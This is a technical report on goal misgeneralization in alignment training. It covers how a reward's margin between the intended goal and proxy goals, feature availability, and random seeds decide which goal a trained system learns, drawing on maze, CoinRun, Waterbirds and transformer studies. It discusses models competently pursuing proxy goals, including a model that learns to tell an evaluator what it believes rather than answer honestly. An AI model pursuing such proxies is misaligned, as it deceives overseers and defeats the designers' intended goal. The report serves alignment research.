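# Giving the intended goal a reliable margin over proxy goals in alignment training

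## What the margin is and why it must hold across seeds

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a reward function scores the outcome, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers have used it to produce programs that play games and control robots, and it is now a standard stage in training large language models. Designers use the reward to try to convey the intended goal, which is the goal they want the trained system to pursue. But a system can earn high reward throughout training while pursuing a different goal.

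*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example using CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent learned a policy, a rule for choosing a move based on what is on the screen, and became reliable at finishing levels. But "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earn the same reward on every training level. Going right is a proxy goal, which means it earns the same or nearly the same reward as the intended goal in training but calls for different behaviour elsewhere. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

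This failure is goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of a proxy goal in situations unlike those in training. An agent that gets stuck at the first obstacle of an unfamiliar level has a capability problem, whereas the CoinRun agent cleared the obstacles and went to the wrong place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the failure as one in which the system still has the abilities that the intended goal requires. The reward in CoinRun was correct, since the agent received it only for getting the coin.

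Shah and colleagues describe how two settings of a network's parameters can both score well on the training data and still behave differently on new data. Which one training reaches depends on the network's inductive biases (its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others) and on random effects such as the initial weights. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, chiefly the initial weights and the order of the data. So a designer who wants training to produce the intended goal has to make that goal fit the reward better than any proxy does, by enough that the seed rarely changes the outcome.

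### Computing the margin

A goal's predictivity is how often it agrees with the training reward. The margin is the intended goal's predictivity minus that of its strongest proxy.

Suppose every training level offers two options and the reward marks one of them as right. The intended goal and the proxy pick the same option on most levels, but they pick different ones on a fraction α, such as levels where the coin is on the left and the end of the level is on the right. We call these levels separating examples and α the separating share. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) calls them distinguishing levels. If the reward is always correct, the intended goal agrees with it on every level and has predictivity 1. The proxy agrees with it only on the other levels, so its predictivity is 1 − α and the margin is α.

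Now let the reward be wrong on a fraction q of the separating examples. With only two options, a reward that is wrong there must favour the proxy. Then:

Predictivity of the intended goal = (1 − α) + α(1 − q)

Predictivity of the proxy = (1 − α) + αq

Margin = α(1 − 2q)

The factor of 2 appears because each error counts twice, once against the intended goal and once for the proxy. Errors on the other levels don't affect the margin because they reduce the reward for both goals by the same amount. With more than two options, a wrong reward may favour a third behaviour. The proxy then gains less than the intended goal loses, so α(1 − 2q) is the worst case for a given q.

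With α = 2% and q = 0.3, the intended goal agrees with the reward on 99.4% of levels and the proxy on 98.6%, so the margin is 0.8 percentage points. A correct reward would have given 2 points. To reach 2 points without fixing the reward, the designer would need separating examples on 5% of levels. At q = 0.5, adding more separating examples doesn't help, and above that, a designer who adds them in good faith strengthens the proxy. With q = 0.6, a separating share of 2% gives a margin of −0.4 points, and raising the share to 10% takes it to −2 points.

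How large q is in practice is mostly unknown. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in separating levels, which amounts to q = 0, but they acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases. That concern seems justified, because separating examples are unusual by construction, and a human judge who relies on the same rule of thumb as the proxy will get many of them wrong.

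### No margin

When α is zero, the reward gives no grounds for choosing between the goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if both have the same set of optimal policies under every distribution of situations available for training. Two goals diverge substantially if, somewhere outside training, every policy that is optimal for the proxy does very badly by the intended goal. The paper proves that when ambiguous goals diverge in this way, a training procedure that may return any agent optimal in training may return one that pursues the proxy in new situations.

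That lemma depends mostly on the condition that training may return any optimal agent. Real training methods favor some optimal agents over others, and the result would not apply to a method that favored the intended goal strongly enough. The lemma also shows only that the proxy can win, not how often, so it could happen on one seed in two or one in a million.

Measuring how often agents learn each goal requires training many of them. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) did this in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, using a case introduced by Langosco and colleagues. An agent learns to reach a yellow line in a maze, then has to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Every training level contained a yellow line, so "go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" always led to the same place. They simplified the maze until a training run took about 40 minutes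 on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. This let them train five sets of 100 agents and one of 512, and evaluate them on over 10 million episodes. Within each set, only the seed varied, which fixed the initial weights and the training levels.

The researchers tested each agent on 1,000 new levels for each choice of objects. In the first set of 100 agents, most strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, and several had no preference but still navigated well. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same 100 agents went for the line while others still went for the gem, and their skills remained mostly intact. The agents had been trained identically except for the seed, so only the seed could account for their different preferences.

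The split between colour and shape was not clean. The network receives an image as three channels, which are grids of numbers for red, green and blue, and yellow shows up in both the red and green channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek argue that each agent settled on an arbitrary channel for finding the line. To check, they trained another 100 agents against a black background and tested whether an agent's preference between a green and a red line predicted its preference between the red line and the yellow gem. It did, with an R² of 0.56, meaning that a little over half of the variation in one preference went with variation in the other. They had expected a tighter fit. They also trained a further 100 agents to reach a red line on black. That line was visible in only one channel, so these agents should not have split at all. When given a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, they still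 divided about evenly, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek have no explanation.

Of the 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one outlier strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. The reported rate of such outliers, about 1 in 500, is uncertain because the agent was found by searching through results from 11 pairs of objects, and a single case in 512 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. Still, a developer who had trained 50 agents would most likely never have seen one.

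Colour doesn't always beat shape when the margin is zero, either. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach coloured shapes in a different maze and found that shape tended to drive their later choices more than colour. They list training each agent on a single seed as a limitation, but argue that their many permutations of colour and shape serve a similar purpose to multiple seeds. That may be true for the population of agents, but for any individual agent, the effect of the training sequence can't be separated from the effect of the seed.

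Transformers, the type of network behind language models, show the same sensitivity. *Shortcut Before Circuit* (Liao and Liang, 2026) trained small ones on artificial documents that assign a value to an item, repeat it several times, and later replace it once. The task is to give the current value. "Take the most recent value" and "take the rarest value" give the same answer on every training document. Across 25 versions of the data and three seeds each, all 75 runs reached at least 99.9% accuracy. The study then edited test documents so that the two rules disagreed, and measured how often the edit moved the model in the direction the rarity rule predicts. In 13 of the 25 versions, this share differed by more than 0.3 between seeds. In the most extreme version, the three seeds gave 0.098, 0.477 and 0.977, with a sampling error of about 0.025. Testing only the lowest of these runs or only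 the highest would have led to confident but opposite conclusions. More test documents would not have revealed the problem, because they make the estimate for one run more precise but give no information about other runs.

### A small positive margin

Once some training levels separate the intended goal from the proxy, pursuing the intended goal earns more reward, so perfect optimization would produce a policy that pursues it. Training is imperfect, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues model this by supposing that it may stop at any policy whose expected return is within some tolerance ε of the best possible. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and a fraction α of training levels separate the goals, a policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most α on average, because it loses nothing on the ordinary levels and at most 1 on each separating level. Training can therefore stop at that policy if α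 is no larger than ε. The same policy can do very badly in deployment, where separating situations may be common.

A noisy reward makes it easier for a proxy to fall within the tolerance. In the worked example, with α = 2% and errors too random for the network to learn, pursuing the proxy lowers measured reward by only 0.8 points. A tolerance of 1 point would admit the proxy under this noisy reward but exclude it under a correct one. The theorem concerns what is possible and leaves out inductive bias by design, so it gives no win rate. Nobody knows ε for a real training run.

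Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, tested something close to the idea that a larger margin wins more often. They trained small transformers to decide whether the sum of five integers is odd or even. A shortcut, whether the largest of the five is odd or even, gave the right answer on a chosen share of the training examples. The labels were always correct, so the margin is the share of training examples on which the shortcut fails. The table gives the number of seeds, out of 30, that scored perfectly on examples where the shortcut is always wrong.

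| Margin | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 10 | 0 |
| 30 points | 2 | 13 |
| 10 points | 0 | 23 |

The larger margin won more often in the one-layer model but less often in the two-layer model. Chou and Hoang suggest that a deeper network learns the shortcut quickly, after which the examples it gets right produce almost no learning signal and the few it gets wrong dominate the updates. Their evidence for this mechanism is correlational.

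In the top row, where the margin is 50 points, the shortcut is no more accurate than chance, so it is hardly a proxy, and the failures may be runs that never learned the sum rule. The comparison between 30 and 10 points is cleaner, but it still goes against the simple rule that a larger margin makes the intended goal more reliable. The criterion is also generous, because a run counts if it is perfect at any checkpoint. When the researchers strengthened weight decay, a penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 two-layer runs at the 10-point margin met the criterion, but 15 of those later fell back towards the shortcut. The outcome therefore depends on the margin as well as other factors, including the depth of the network and the availability of each feature, meaning how easily the network can extract and use it.

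### A negative margin

When the margin is negative, the proxy earns more reward than the intended goal, so a run that ends up with the intended goal gets less reward than it could have. This may happen on some seeds, particularly if the proxy is hard to learn, but longer or better training presumably makes it rarer.

Friedl and colleagues prove a strong version of this. They consider an AI system that answers questions and an evaluator who marks the answers. The intended goal is to answer honestly, and the proxy is to give whatever answer the evaluator believes. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern that the system can learn, every agent that performs optimally gives the evaluator's answer. The formula for the margin gives the same result. The two goals differ only where the evaluator is wrong, so q is 1 for this proxy and the margin is −α.

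In the worked example, a reward that is wrong on 30% of the 2% of separating levels is wrong on 0.6% of all levels. If those errors are random, the intended goal leads "go right" by 0.8 points, and that is the margin. If they follow a learnable pattern, "do whatever the reward function marks as correct" becomes a proxy with 100% predictivity. The intended goal has 99.4%, so the margin is −0.6 points. A designer who checked only "go right" would still report a positive margin.

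### Why an average over seeds is not enough

A developer of a large system will typically deploy one run. The chance that this run pursues the intended goal is the win rate across seeds, which is the share of runs, identical except for the seed, that end up pursuing that goal. An average score doesn't measure this. If ten runs average 90% on situations that separate the goals, each run might err in a tenth of those situations, or nine runs might be perfect while one pursues the proxy every time. In the second case, the developer has a one in ten chance of deploying a system that is wrong wherever the goals diverge. Every copy of that system has the same weights, so the errors do not cancel out over many users.

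*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) shows the problem in language models. The researchers tried to stop bad behaviour learned in one setting from spreading to others, mainly by training models on specially written documents before reinforcement learning. The point at which misbehaviour set in varied widely between seeds, and the researchers warn that their averaged curves hide this. One collection of documents kept misbehaviour near its lowest level on every seed. Every other collection, and a rival method that works through the prompt, had at least one seed on which the bad behaviour spread, so a developer deploying a single run could not rely on them.

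The spread across seeds can also be too wide for a mean to describe. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of cities, changing only the seed, and then fine-tuned each on a new task. The final losses from the first stage were all within 5% of one another, but accuracy on combinations of cities left out of the fine-tuning data ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 15 models reached 0.30, and they included just 2 of the 27 with the lowest first-stage losses, about as many as a random draw would give. The experiment measured skill rather than goals, so it is evidence about how much seeds can matter but not about which goal wins. For most of the models that Yang and Park fine-tuned repeatedly, the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the first-stage seed. A developer who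 repeats only the last stage, starting from one pretrained model, may therefore see runs agree because they share that model, and wrongly conclude that the result would hold across pretraining seeds.

### Diversification and decorrelation

Designers often respond to worries about generalization by widening the range of training situations. This diversification raises the margin only if some of the new situations separate the goals. In CoinRun a program generates the levels, so the agent keeps meeting new layouts and obstacles. Langosco and colleagues found that this variety did not prevent goal misgeneralization and concluded that "diversity of a different sort is needed". A million more levels with the coin at the right-hand end would leave α at zero. They might even make the failure worse, since this kind of variety makes the agent more competent in unfamiliar levels, and so better at reaching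 the right-hand end when the coin is elsewhere.

Decorrelation is more specific because the designer changes the data so that a particular proxy no longer agrees with the reward. For example, moving the coin around means that "go right" no longer matches the reward.

More varied training sometimes separates the intended goal from a proxy that nobody has identified. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a small grid where monsters chase it and shields protect it. Monsters were almost always present during the 25-step training episodes, so an agent that always preferred shields did well. When tested on 200-step episodes, it kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this because the agent then encountered situations without monsters, where shields are useless. A designer could have lengthened the episodes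 for unrelated reasons and removed the proxy without knowing it existed.

Decorrelation can't benefit from such luck, because it acts only on the proxy that the designer has named. In CoinRun, the coin lay next to a wall, and Langosco and colleagues considered that their agent might have learned "go to the wall", though further experiments favoured "go right". If a designer moved the coin and its wall together, the intended goal would be separated from "go right" on many levels but would still coincide with "go to the wall" on every level. The margin would still be zero, because it depends on the strongest proxy.

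## Listing the proxy goals and measuring how easily each is learned

A designer can't compute the margin without first knowing what the proxies are. Before changing any training data, the designer would do the following:

1. List candidate proxies. They come from whatever stayed fixed, or changed along with the reward, across the training situations. In CoinRun that covers the right-hand end of the level and the wall beside the coin.
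2. Measure how often each candidate agrees with the reward. For labelled data, this means giving every example the label that the proxy would give it and counting the matches. For reinforcement learning, the designer can write a short program that follows the proxy and score it on the training levels.
3. Measure each candidate's availability in the network that training will start from, because an easy proxy can win even when the intended goal agrees with the reward more often.

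Counting agreement is mostly bookkeeping. Building the list and measuring availability are much harder.

### Building the list

Researchers who study image classifiers call a proxy feature a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field has no shared formal definition of a shortcut, and argues that a definition has to compare features. One feature is a shortcut relative to another if a model wrongly relies on it more. This can be seen on examples where the two features conflict. To compare the intended goal with its proxies, the designer therefore has to write it down as precisely as them.

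A trial run can correct the list of proxy goals. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) trained an image network called ResNet-18 to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using Waterbirds, a standard set of images of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, so the background alone gives the right answer 95% of the time. They checked the network's answers on each combination of bird and background. It classified as waterbirds 93% of waterbirds over water, 47% of waterbirds over land, 24% of landbirds over water and under 1% of landbirds over land.

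Judging by the majority in each group, the network's rule was closer to "waterbird, but only if there is also water" than to "look at the background". The combined rule describes the network only approximately, because the 47% is close to an even split. It matches 98.7% of the training labels, so the intended goal's margin over it was 1.3 points. A designer who had listed only the background would have computed a margin of 5 points, and the combined rule would be easy to leave off a list because it contains the intended feature.

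### Predictivity against availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses artificial data in which predictivity and availability can be set separately. Each example has a label, +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers: the core feature, which represents the intended goal, and the shortcut. Each number follows a bell curve with variance 1, centred at μ when the label is +1 and at −μ when it is −1. A feature's predictivity, ρ, is the probability that its sign matches the label. A μ of about 1.28 gives ρ = 0.90, and a μ of about 1.04 gives ρ = 0.85.

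The network doesn't receive the hidden numbers themselves. Its input is a list of 100 numbers:

x = a_s z_s w_s + a_c z_c w_c

Here z_s and z_c are the shortcut and core features, and each w is a random direction of length 1. The factor a is the feature's amplification, which covers making a signal stronger and repeating it in more places. Doubling a doesn't change predictivity, because the sign of z stays the same. The other form of availability in the study is nesting, in which the researchers can pass a feature's part through several layers of a random network before adding it to the input. The information is still there, but the trained network has to undo more processing to get at it.

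Some use of the shortcut is legitimate, because the two features together predict the label slightly better than either does alone. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with a Bayes-optimal classifier, which makes as few errors as the data allow. They tested both on 900 points spread evenly over the combinations of the two features, and computed:

Reliance = alignment with the shortcut's sign − alignment with the core feature's sign

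Shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

Reliance is +1 for a classifier that follows only the shortcut and −1 for one that follows only the core feature.

When the core and shortcut features both had a predictivity of 0.90, networks relied more on whichever was more amplified. With the shortcut amplified 64 times relative to the core feature, an eight-layer network was still biased toward the shortcut when the core feature had a 5-point margin in predictivity (0.90 against 0.85). Hermann and colleagues conclude that a network can rely more on a less predictive feature than on a more predictive one if the less predictive feature is available enough.

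A network that "prefers" the shortcut in this sense may still follow the core feature more, because the bias is measured relative to the optimal classifier. The two features have a correlation of 0.6 within each class, and at predictivities of 0.90 and 0.85 the optimal classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut. Its reliance is about −0.67, so a network would need a bias above 0.67 to follow the shortcut more than the core feature. The example network that the paper plots has a bias of 0.53. A positive bias at this setting therefore shows that the network relied on the shortcut far more than the data justify, but doesn't by itself show that the shortcut decided most conflicts.

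With amplification fixed at 64 times and shortcut predictivity at 0.85, deeper networks were more biased. A linear network, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, showed little bias, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias. In a smaller experiment with three runs per setting, networks also relied more on a lightly nested feature than on a deeply nested one of equal amplitude.

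Deeper networks do not always need larger margins. Depth can make a network more likely to learn a shortcut, but it can also let it learn an intended goal that a shallower network cannot. At small margins, Chou and Hoang's two-layer transformers learned the intended rule far more often than their one-layer ones, perhaps because the rule was too hard for one layer.

The effect also appears in images. Hermann and colleagues drew each feature as a coloured shape and found that ResNet-18 over-relied on a shape with four times the area, even when its colour was less predictive. On the Waterbirds dataset, they fixed the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and raised the background's. Accuracy on images where bird and background conflict fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, cutting patches out of the background and removing the background's colour each improved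 accuracy on those images, although none of them affects how well the background predicts the label. A designer can therefore alter a feature's availability as well as measure it.

Later work has made availability look less like a fixed property of a feature. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) calls availability much harder to define than predictivity and lists several competing accounts of what makes a feature simple, including how few parameters a model needs to learn it and how easily a linear readout can find it before training. Paren's data use parity features. Each input is a string of bits, and the label depends on whether a particular subset of about half the bits contains an odd number of ones. Flipping some labels at random lowers predictivity, while lengthening the string lowers availability because the network has to find the right subset among more possibilities, 252 for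 10 bits and 184,756 for 20.

On these data, transformers handled noisy labels better than multi-layer perceptrons (the simplest kind of layered network), but had trouble with long strings even with plenty of data. Under a fixed training budget, adding distinct examples could slow a transformer's learning so much that its final accuracy fell. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so architecture may not explain the whole difference. Whatever the cause, a designer's ranking of proxies by availability may not hold if the network, dataset size or training budget changes.

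### Availability as alignment with the tangent kernel

Amplification is a dial on artificial data. To rank proxies in real data, a designer needs a measure that works for any way of labelling the examples, and the neural tangent kernel provides one. The kernel gives a number for each pair of examples. It is large if a small training step on one example would also move the network's output on the other by a lot, and near zero if the step would leave the other output alone. In symbols:

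k(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where ∇f(x) lists how the output on x responds to a small change in each parameter. For n examples, these numbers form an n × n table, K.

The eigenvectors of such a table, K, are patterns of answers across the examples, each with an eigenvalue λ. In a very wide network trained on squared error, K hardly changes during training, and the remaining error along a pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is training time. A pattern with ten times the eigenvalue therefore takes a tenth of the time to learn.

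Hermann and colleagues used this kernel to work out how predictivity and amplification trade off. In a linear network, amplification does not affect which feature the output responds to more. In an approximation to a wide two-layer nonlinear network, the output responds more to the feature with the larger product aμ. For predictivities of 0.90 and 0.85, this is the shortcut once its amplification is about 1.24 times the core feature's. That threshold is far below the 64 times in the experiment, but the result shows only which response is larger, and near the threshold the difference could be too small to notice. The derivation also assumes that examples of the same class lie close together, which fits poorly with features that are wrong 10 or 15% of the time.

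Lim and colleagues turned the kernel into a measure of availability. Let g be the list of labels, +1 or −1, that a proxy would give to a sample of training examples. Then:

Availability of g = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖)

Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the overall size of g and K. The score is high when the proxy's labels line up with the patterns that have the largest eigenvalues, which the network learns fastest. Lim and colleagues computed K from the network's gradients on 500 random training examples, then compared the scores for the true labels and the proxy's labels.

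They also proved, for linear networks and clustered data, that features of larger clusters tend to have larger eigenvalues and can keep more influence after training. Suppose two clusters, centered one unit from the origin in perpendicular directions, hold 95% and 5% of the data. The formula gives the larger cluster's feature about ten times the weight if the variance within each cluster is 1, but equal weight if the variance is zero. Rare examples therefore lose influence partly because the data around them are spread out.

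The tests used a small two-layer network on handwritten digits, with a colour or a corner patch as the shortcut, and ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, celebrity photographs, and pictures of dogs and cats. The shortcut labels were more available than the true ones in every case except the pretrained dogs-and-cats network and one altered version of Waterbirds. Enlarging the corner patch raised its availability, as the theory predicts. The gaps were sometimes small. For coloured digits, the shortcut led by 0.098, with a spread of 0.013 over five runs. For Waterbirds under the most common loss function, it led by 0.015 with a reported spread of 0.045, which would not by itself be evidence of a lead. Two other loss functions gave leads of 0.018 with spreads below 0.008.

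Some of the other results limit how a designer could use the score:

- It depends on earlier training. When a network started from random weights, an animal's colour was more available than its species, and the network relied on colour. When the network had already trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection that includes dogs and cats, the order reversed, and so did the network's behaviour.
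- It isn't independent of predictivity. Strengthening the correlation between shortcut and true labels raised the shortcut's availability too, so the two measurements partly count the same thing.
- It can rank the winning proxy too low. On a version of Waterbirds with smaller birds, an untrained network began by calling every bird a landbird, which is right for 78% of the training images. The background's score stayed below that of the true labels throughout, yet the network's test answers matched the background better than the true labels.

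The last case matters most for a designer who wants to shorten the list, because dropping every proxy with a low score would have removed the one the model learned. The positive results also rely partly on hindsight. For the photographs, Lim and colleagues found the shortcut labels by inspecting a trained network's answers, so the experiments mostly show that proxies already known to be learned had high scores. They provide less evidence on whether the score can identify such proxies in a long list before training.

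### Predicting goals with latent policy gradients

All of this evidence comes from classifiers, but the designer of a reinforcement-learning environment wants to know what an agent will pursue. Brown and Young developed latent policy gradients for their maze agents. This method predicts an agent's goals from its training history by simulating a much simpler learner.

The study trained 298 agents to reach a coloured shape, some on one goal and others on two goals in succession. For 190 of the agents, training also included distractors, which are objects that earn no reward. Each agent was then placed in mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 pairs of the 24 objects made from four colours and six shapes. The study recorded which object the agent reached first in 100 episodes per pair. Nothing in training fixed these choices, but they were fairly consistent. When each object was given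 a score, similar to a chess rating, the scores correctly predicted which of two objects an agent chose more often in 89.7% of the comparisons left out of the fitting.

The simulation then works like this:

1. Use ten latent variables, as many as there are colours and shapes, in place of the agent's 4.8 million parameters.
2. Convert them into a value for each object. A table called the saliency matrix, S, sets how fast each feature gains value and how far training on one feature changes the value of another. An object's value is the sum for its colour and its shape, and the higher it is, the more likely the simulated agent is to choose that object.
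3. Simulate a training stage by adjusting the latent variables in 100 small steps, each of which raises the probability of reaching the goal. An extra term, with strength τ, stops this probability from climbing all the way to 1.
4. For an agent with a second goal, carry on from where the first stage ended.
5. Compare the predicted choices with the real ones and adjust S, τ and the starting value to reduce the mismatch. That is 57 numbers in total, shared by all 298 agents.

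A simplified case shows why a goal learned early can persist. Suppose every feature starts at zero and learns at the same rate, without affecting the others. Training stops raising the goal's value at 1/τ, which is about 1.4 for the fitted τ of 0.70. An agent trained on blue diamonds ends with 0.7 each for blue and diamond. Training it next on red crosses adds 0.7 each to red and cross but leaves blue and diamond unchanged, so the agent still values blue diamonds. If the second goal is a blue cross instead, blue already supplies 0.7, and the two features split the remaining 0.7 equally. Blue rises to 1.05 and cross to 0.35, which is half of what cross would reach in a fresh agent.

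The real agents behaved the same way. Features of the first goal kept much of their value after training on the second, and a feature shared by both goals grew stronger while the new one stayed weak. A proxy may therefore be hard to replace with later training, because if the intended goal overlaps with what the agent already pursues, the agent can earn its reward without learning much about the rest of the intended goal.

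The fitted saliency matrix also measures the availability of goals. On its scale of learning strength, crosses scored 8.9, plus signs and rings 6.1, blue 4.8, red 4.5, diamonds 3.5 and black, the colour of the walls, 1.6. So shape tends to matter more than colour, but not always. An agent trained on a red cross mostly went for crosses, but one trained on a red diamond mostly went for red things.

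Excluding near-ties, the model correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 87.7% of comparisons, or 79.0% after Brown and Young removed the chance of reaching neither object from the calculation. When they fitted it only to agents with a single training stage, it still predicted two-stage agents far better than chance. Training history matters, since ignoring the first stage cut accuracy to 77.3%. But a version that treated both goals as simultaneous reached 87.1%, so tracking the order of the stages adds little accuracy, even though reversing the order changed the behaviour of real agents whose goals shared a feature.

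Adding up separate values for colour and shape suits objects that consist of a colour and a shape. Brown and Young acknowledge that other goals may not break down this way. The researchers also knew the ten features in advance, because they had drawn the objects themselves.

### Unlisted proxies and language models

Outside such a setting, nobody can list every proxy. Five yes-or-no features allow more than four billion rules for giving a yes-or-no answer. Most of those rules fit the reward badly or are hard to learn, but people are poor at guessing which ones remain. Few would have listed a single colour channel of the image, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect their agents used to find the line. A margin computed from a list is an upper bound, because the margin depends on the strongest proxy and adding another proxy can lower it but never raise it. Testing on proxies kept off the list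 gives some idea of how much the list misses.

The counting step carries over well to language models. A designer can label answers by length or format and check how often the longer or tidier answer earned the higher reward. The availability measures carry over less easily. The kernel score assumes a network with one output per example, while a language model produces a probability for every possible next token. The score also changed direction after pretraining on relevant images, and language models are pretrained very extensively. Fitting latent policy gradients required 298 trained agents, which is feasible for small mazes but not for large models.

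A more realistic option would be to measure availability in the model itself. The designer could fine-tune a separate copy for each candidate goal, using data where only that goal predicts the label, then compare how many steps the copies take to learn. Paren did something similar by training networks on one parity feature at a time. Ranking the goals this way would at least reflect the model's own architecture and pretraining, but none of these studies tests whether such a ranking predicts which goal a language model ends up pursuing.

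## Estimating how large the margin must be

Listing the proxies and measuring how often each one agrees with the reward doesn't tell a designer whether the margin is large enough. If 2% of training examples separate the intended goal from a proxy, the intended goal might win on 58 of 100 seeds or on 99, and the designer would want to know which before starting a large training run. A simple calculation can show what that number would depend on, and several theorems cover parts of the problem that the calculation leaves out, but none of the theory below gives the number for a real system.

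### A toy race

The following example was made up for this report, and its inputs are assumed, not measured. In it, a network contains one feature, A, that supports the intended goal and another, B, that supports the proxy goal. Both start out very weak and grow exponentially, at rates s_A and s_B. The network pursues the goal whose feature reaches full strength first.

A feature that starts at a thousandth of its full strength has to grow by a factor of 1,000, and the natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9. This log-distance, L, differs between seeds because the initial weights are random. Suppose that L_A and L_B are independent and follow normal distributions with the same mean, μ, and the same standard deviation, σ. Then:

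1. Feature A needs time L_A/s_A to reach full strength, and B needs L_B/s_B.
2. A arrives first when L_A/s_A < L_B/s_B, which is the same as s_A L_B − s_B L_A > 0.
3. That difference follows a normal distribution with mean μ(s_A − s_B) and standard deviation σ√(s_A² + s_B²).

The share of seeds on which A arrives first is therefore:

Win rate = Φ( μ(s_A − s_B) / (σ√(s_A² + s_B²)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

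The separating share, α, enters through the growth rates. Early in training, every example has about the same influence. If the labels are correct, all the examples strengthen A, so s_A = 1. A fraction 1 − α of them strengthen B and the remaining α weaken it, which leaves a net rate of 1 − 2α. A more available proxy grows faster on the same examples, so s_B = r(1 − 2α), where r is the proxy's availability divided by that of the intended feature. With μ = 6.9 and σ = 1, the formula gives these win rates:

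| Separating share (α) | Equal availability | Proxy 1.5 times as available |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 3% |
| 2% | 58% | 4% |
| 5% | 70% | 8% |
| 10% | 86% | 19% |
| 20% | 99% | 70% |
| 30% | over 99.9% | 99% |

When the intended goal and the proxy are equally available, a separating share of 2% gives the intended goal a win rate barely above 50%, and a 99% win rate requires a share of about 20%. If the proxy is 1.5 times as available, the intended goal needs a share of about 17% to win half the time and about 30% to win 99% of the time.

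Errors in the reward slow A down and speed B up. If the reward is wrong on a fraction q of the separating examples, A's rate becomes 1 − 2αq and B's becomes r(1 − 2α(1 − q)). At equal availability, the margin is α(1 − 2q), half the gap between the two rates. With α = 2%, raising q from 0 to 0.3 lowers the win rate from 58% to 53%.

The required share depends heavily on σ. A σ of 1 means a typical seed makes a feature's starting strength larger or smaller by a factor of about 2.7. Doubling σ raises the share needed for a 99% win rate from 20% to 35%, and halving it lowers the share to 11%. Both figures assume equal availability.

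An available proxy may also start ahead instead of growing faster. If the two features are otherwise equal but the proxy starts ten times as strong, the intended goal's win rate at a separating share of 10% drops from 86% to 24%. A designer who measured only how fast each feature grows would miss the head start.

In the race model, a larger margin always helps, but Chou and Hoang found that it didn't always help in their two-layer transformers. This may be because the race stops when the first feature arrives, whereas real training continues after that.

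### After the proxy gets ahead

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss. With two labels, each example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to one minus the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. An untrained network gives each label about 50%, so this factor starts at about 0.5 for every example.

Suppose that α is 2% and the network has learned the proxy first, so that it gives 98% probability to the proxy's answer on every example. Each ordinary example now has a pull of 0.02, and each separating example has a pull of 0.98. Weighted by how common they are, the ordinary examples contribute 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 and the separating examples contribute 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, so 2% of the data supplies half of the learning signal. The two halves pull the proxy in opposite directions, which stops it growing. They pull the intended feature in the same direction,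 so it continues to grow and can still recover from falling behind early in training.

But the combined pull on the intended feature is only 0.039, about a thirteenth of what it was at the start. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this kind of effect gradient starvation. It considered a class in which one feature appears in every example and another in only some. Once the network detects the common feature, updates for the rarer one shrink, so the network learns it more slowly.

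*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proved a version of this for cross-entropy loss. The proof uses the approximation of a very wide network, in which the tangent kernel stays fixed. Write s₁ and s₂ for the strengths of two features, whose squares are eigenvalues of the kernel, and z₂* for the network's response to the second feature at the end of training. If the first feature is stronger and the two are weakly coupled, meaning that their weights overlap slightly across the examples, then:

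dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0

Strengthening the first feature reduces what the network ultimately learns about the second. The result gives the direction of this effect but not its size, and it depends on the loss function. With squared error and a fixed kernel, the network learns each pattern at its own rate, independently of the others.

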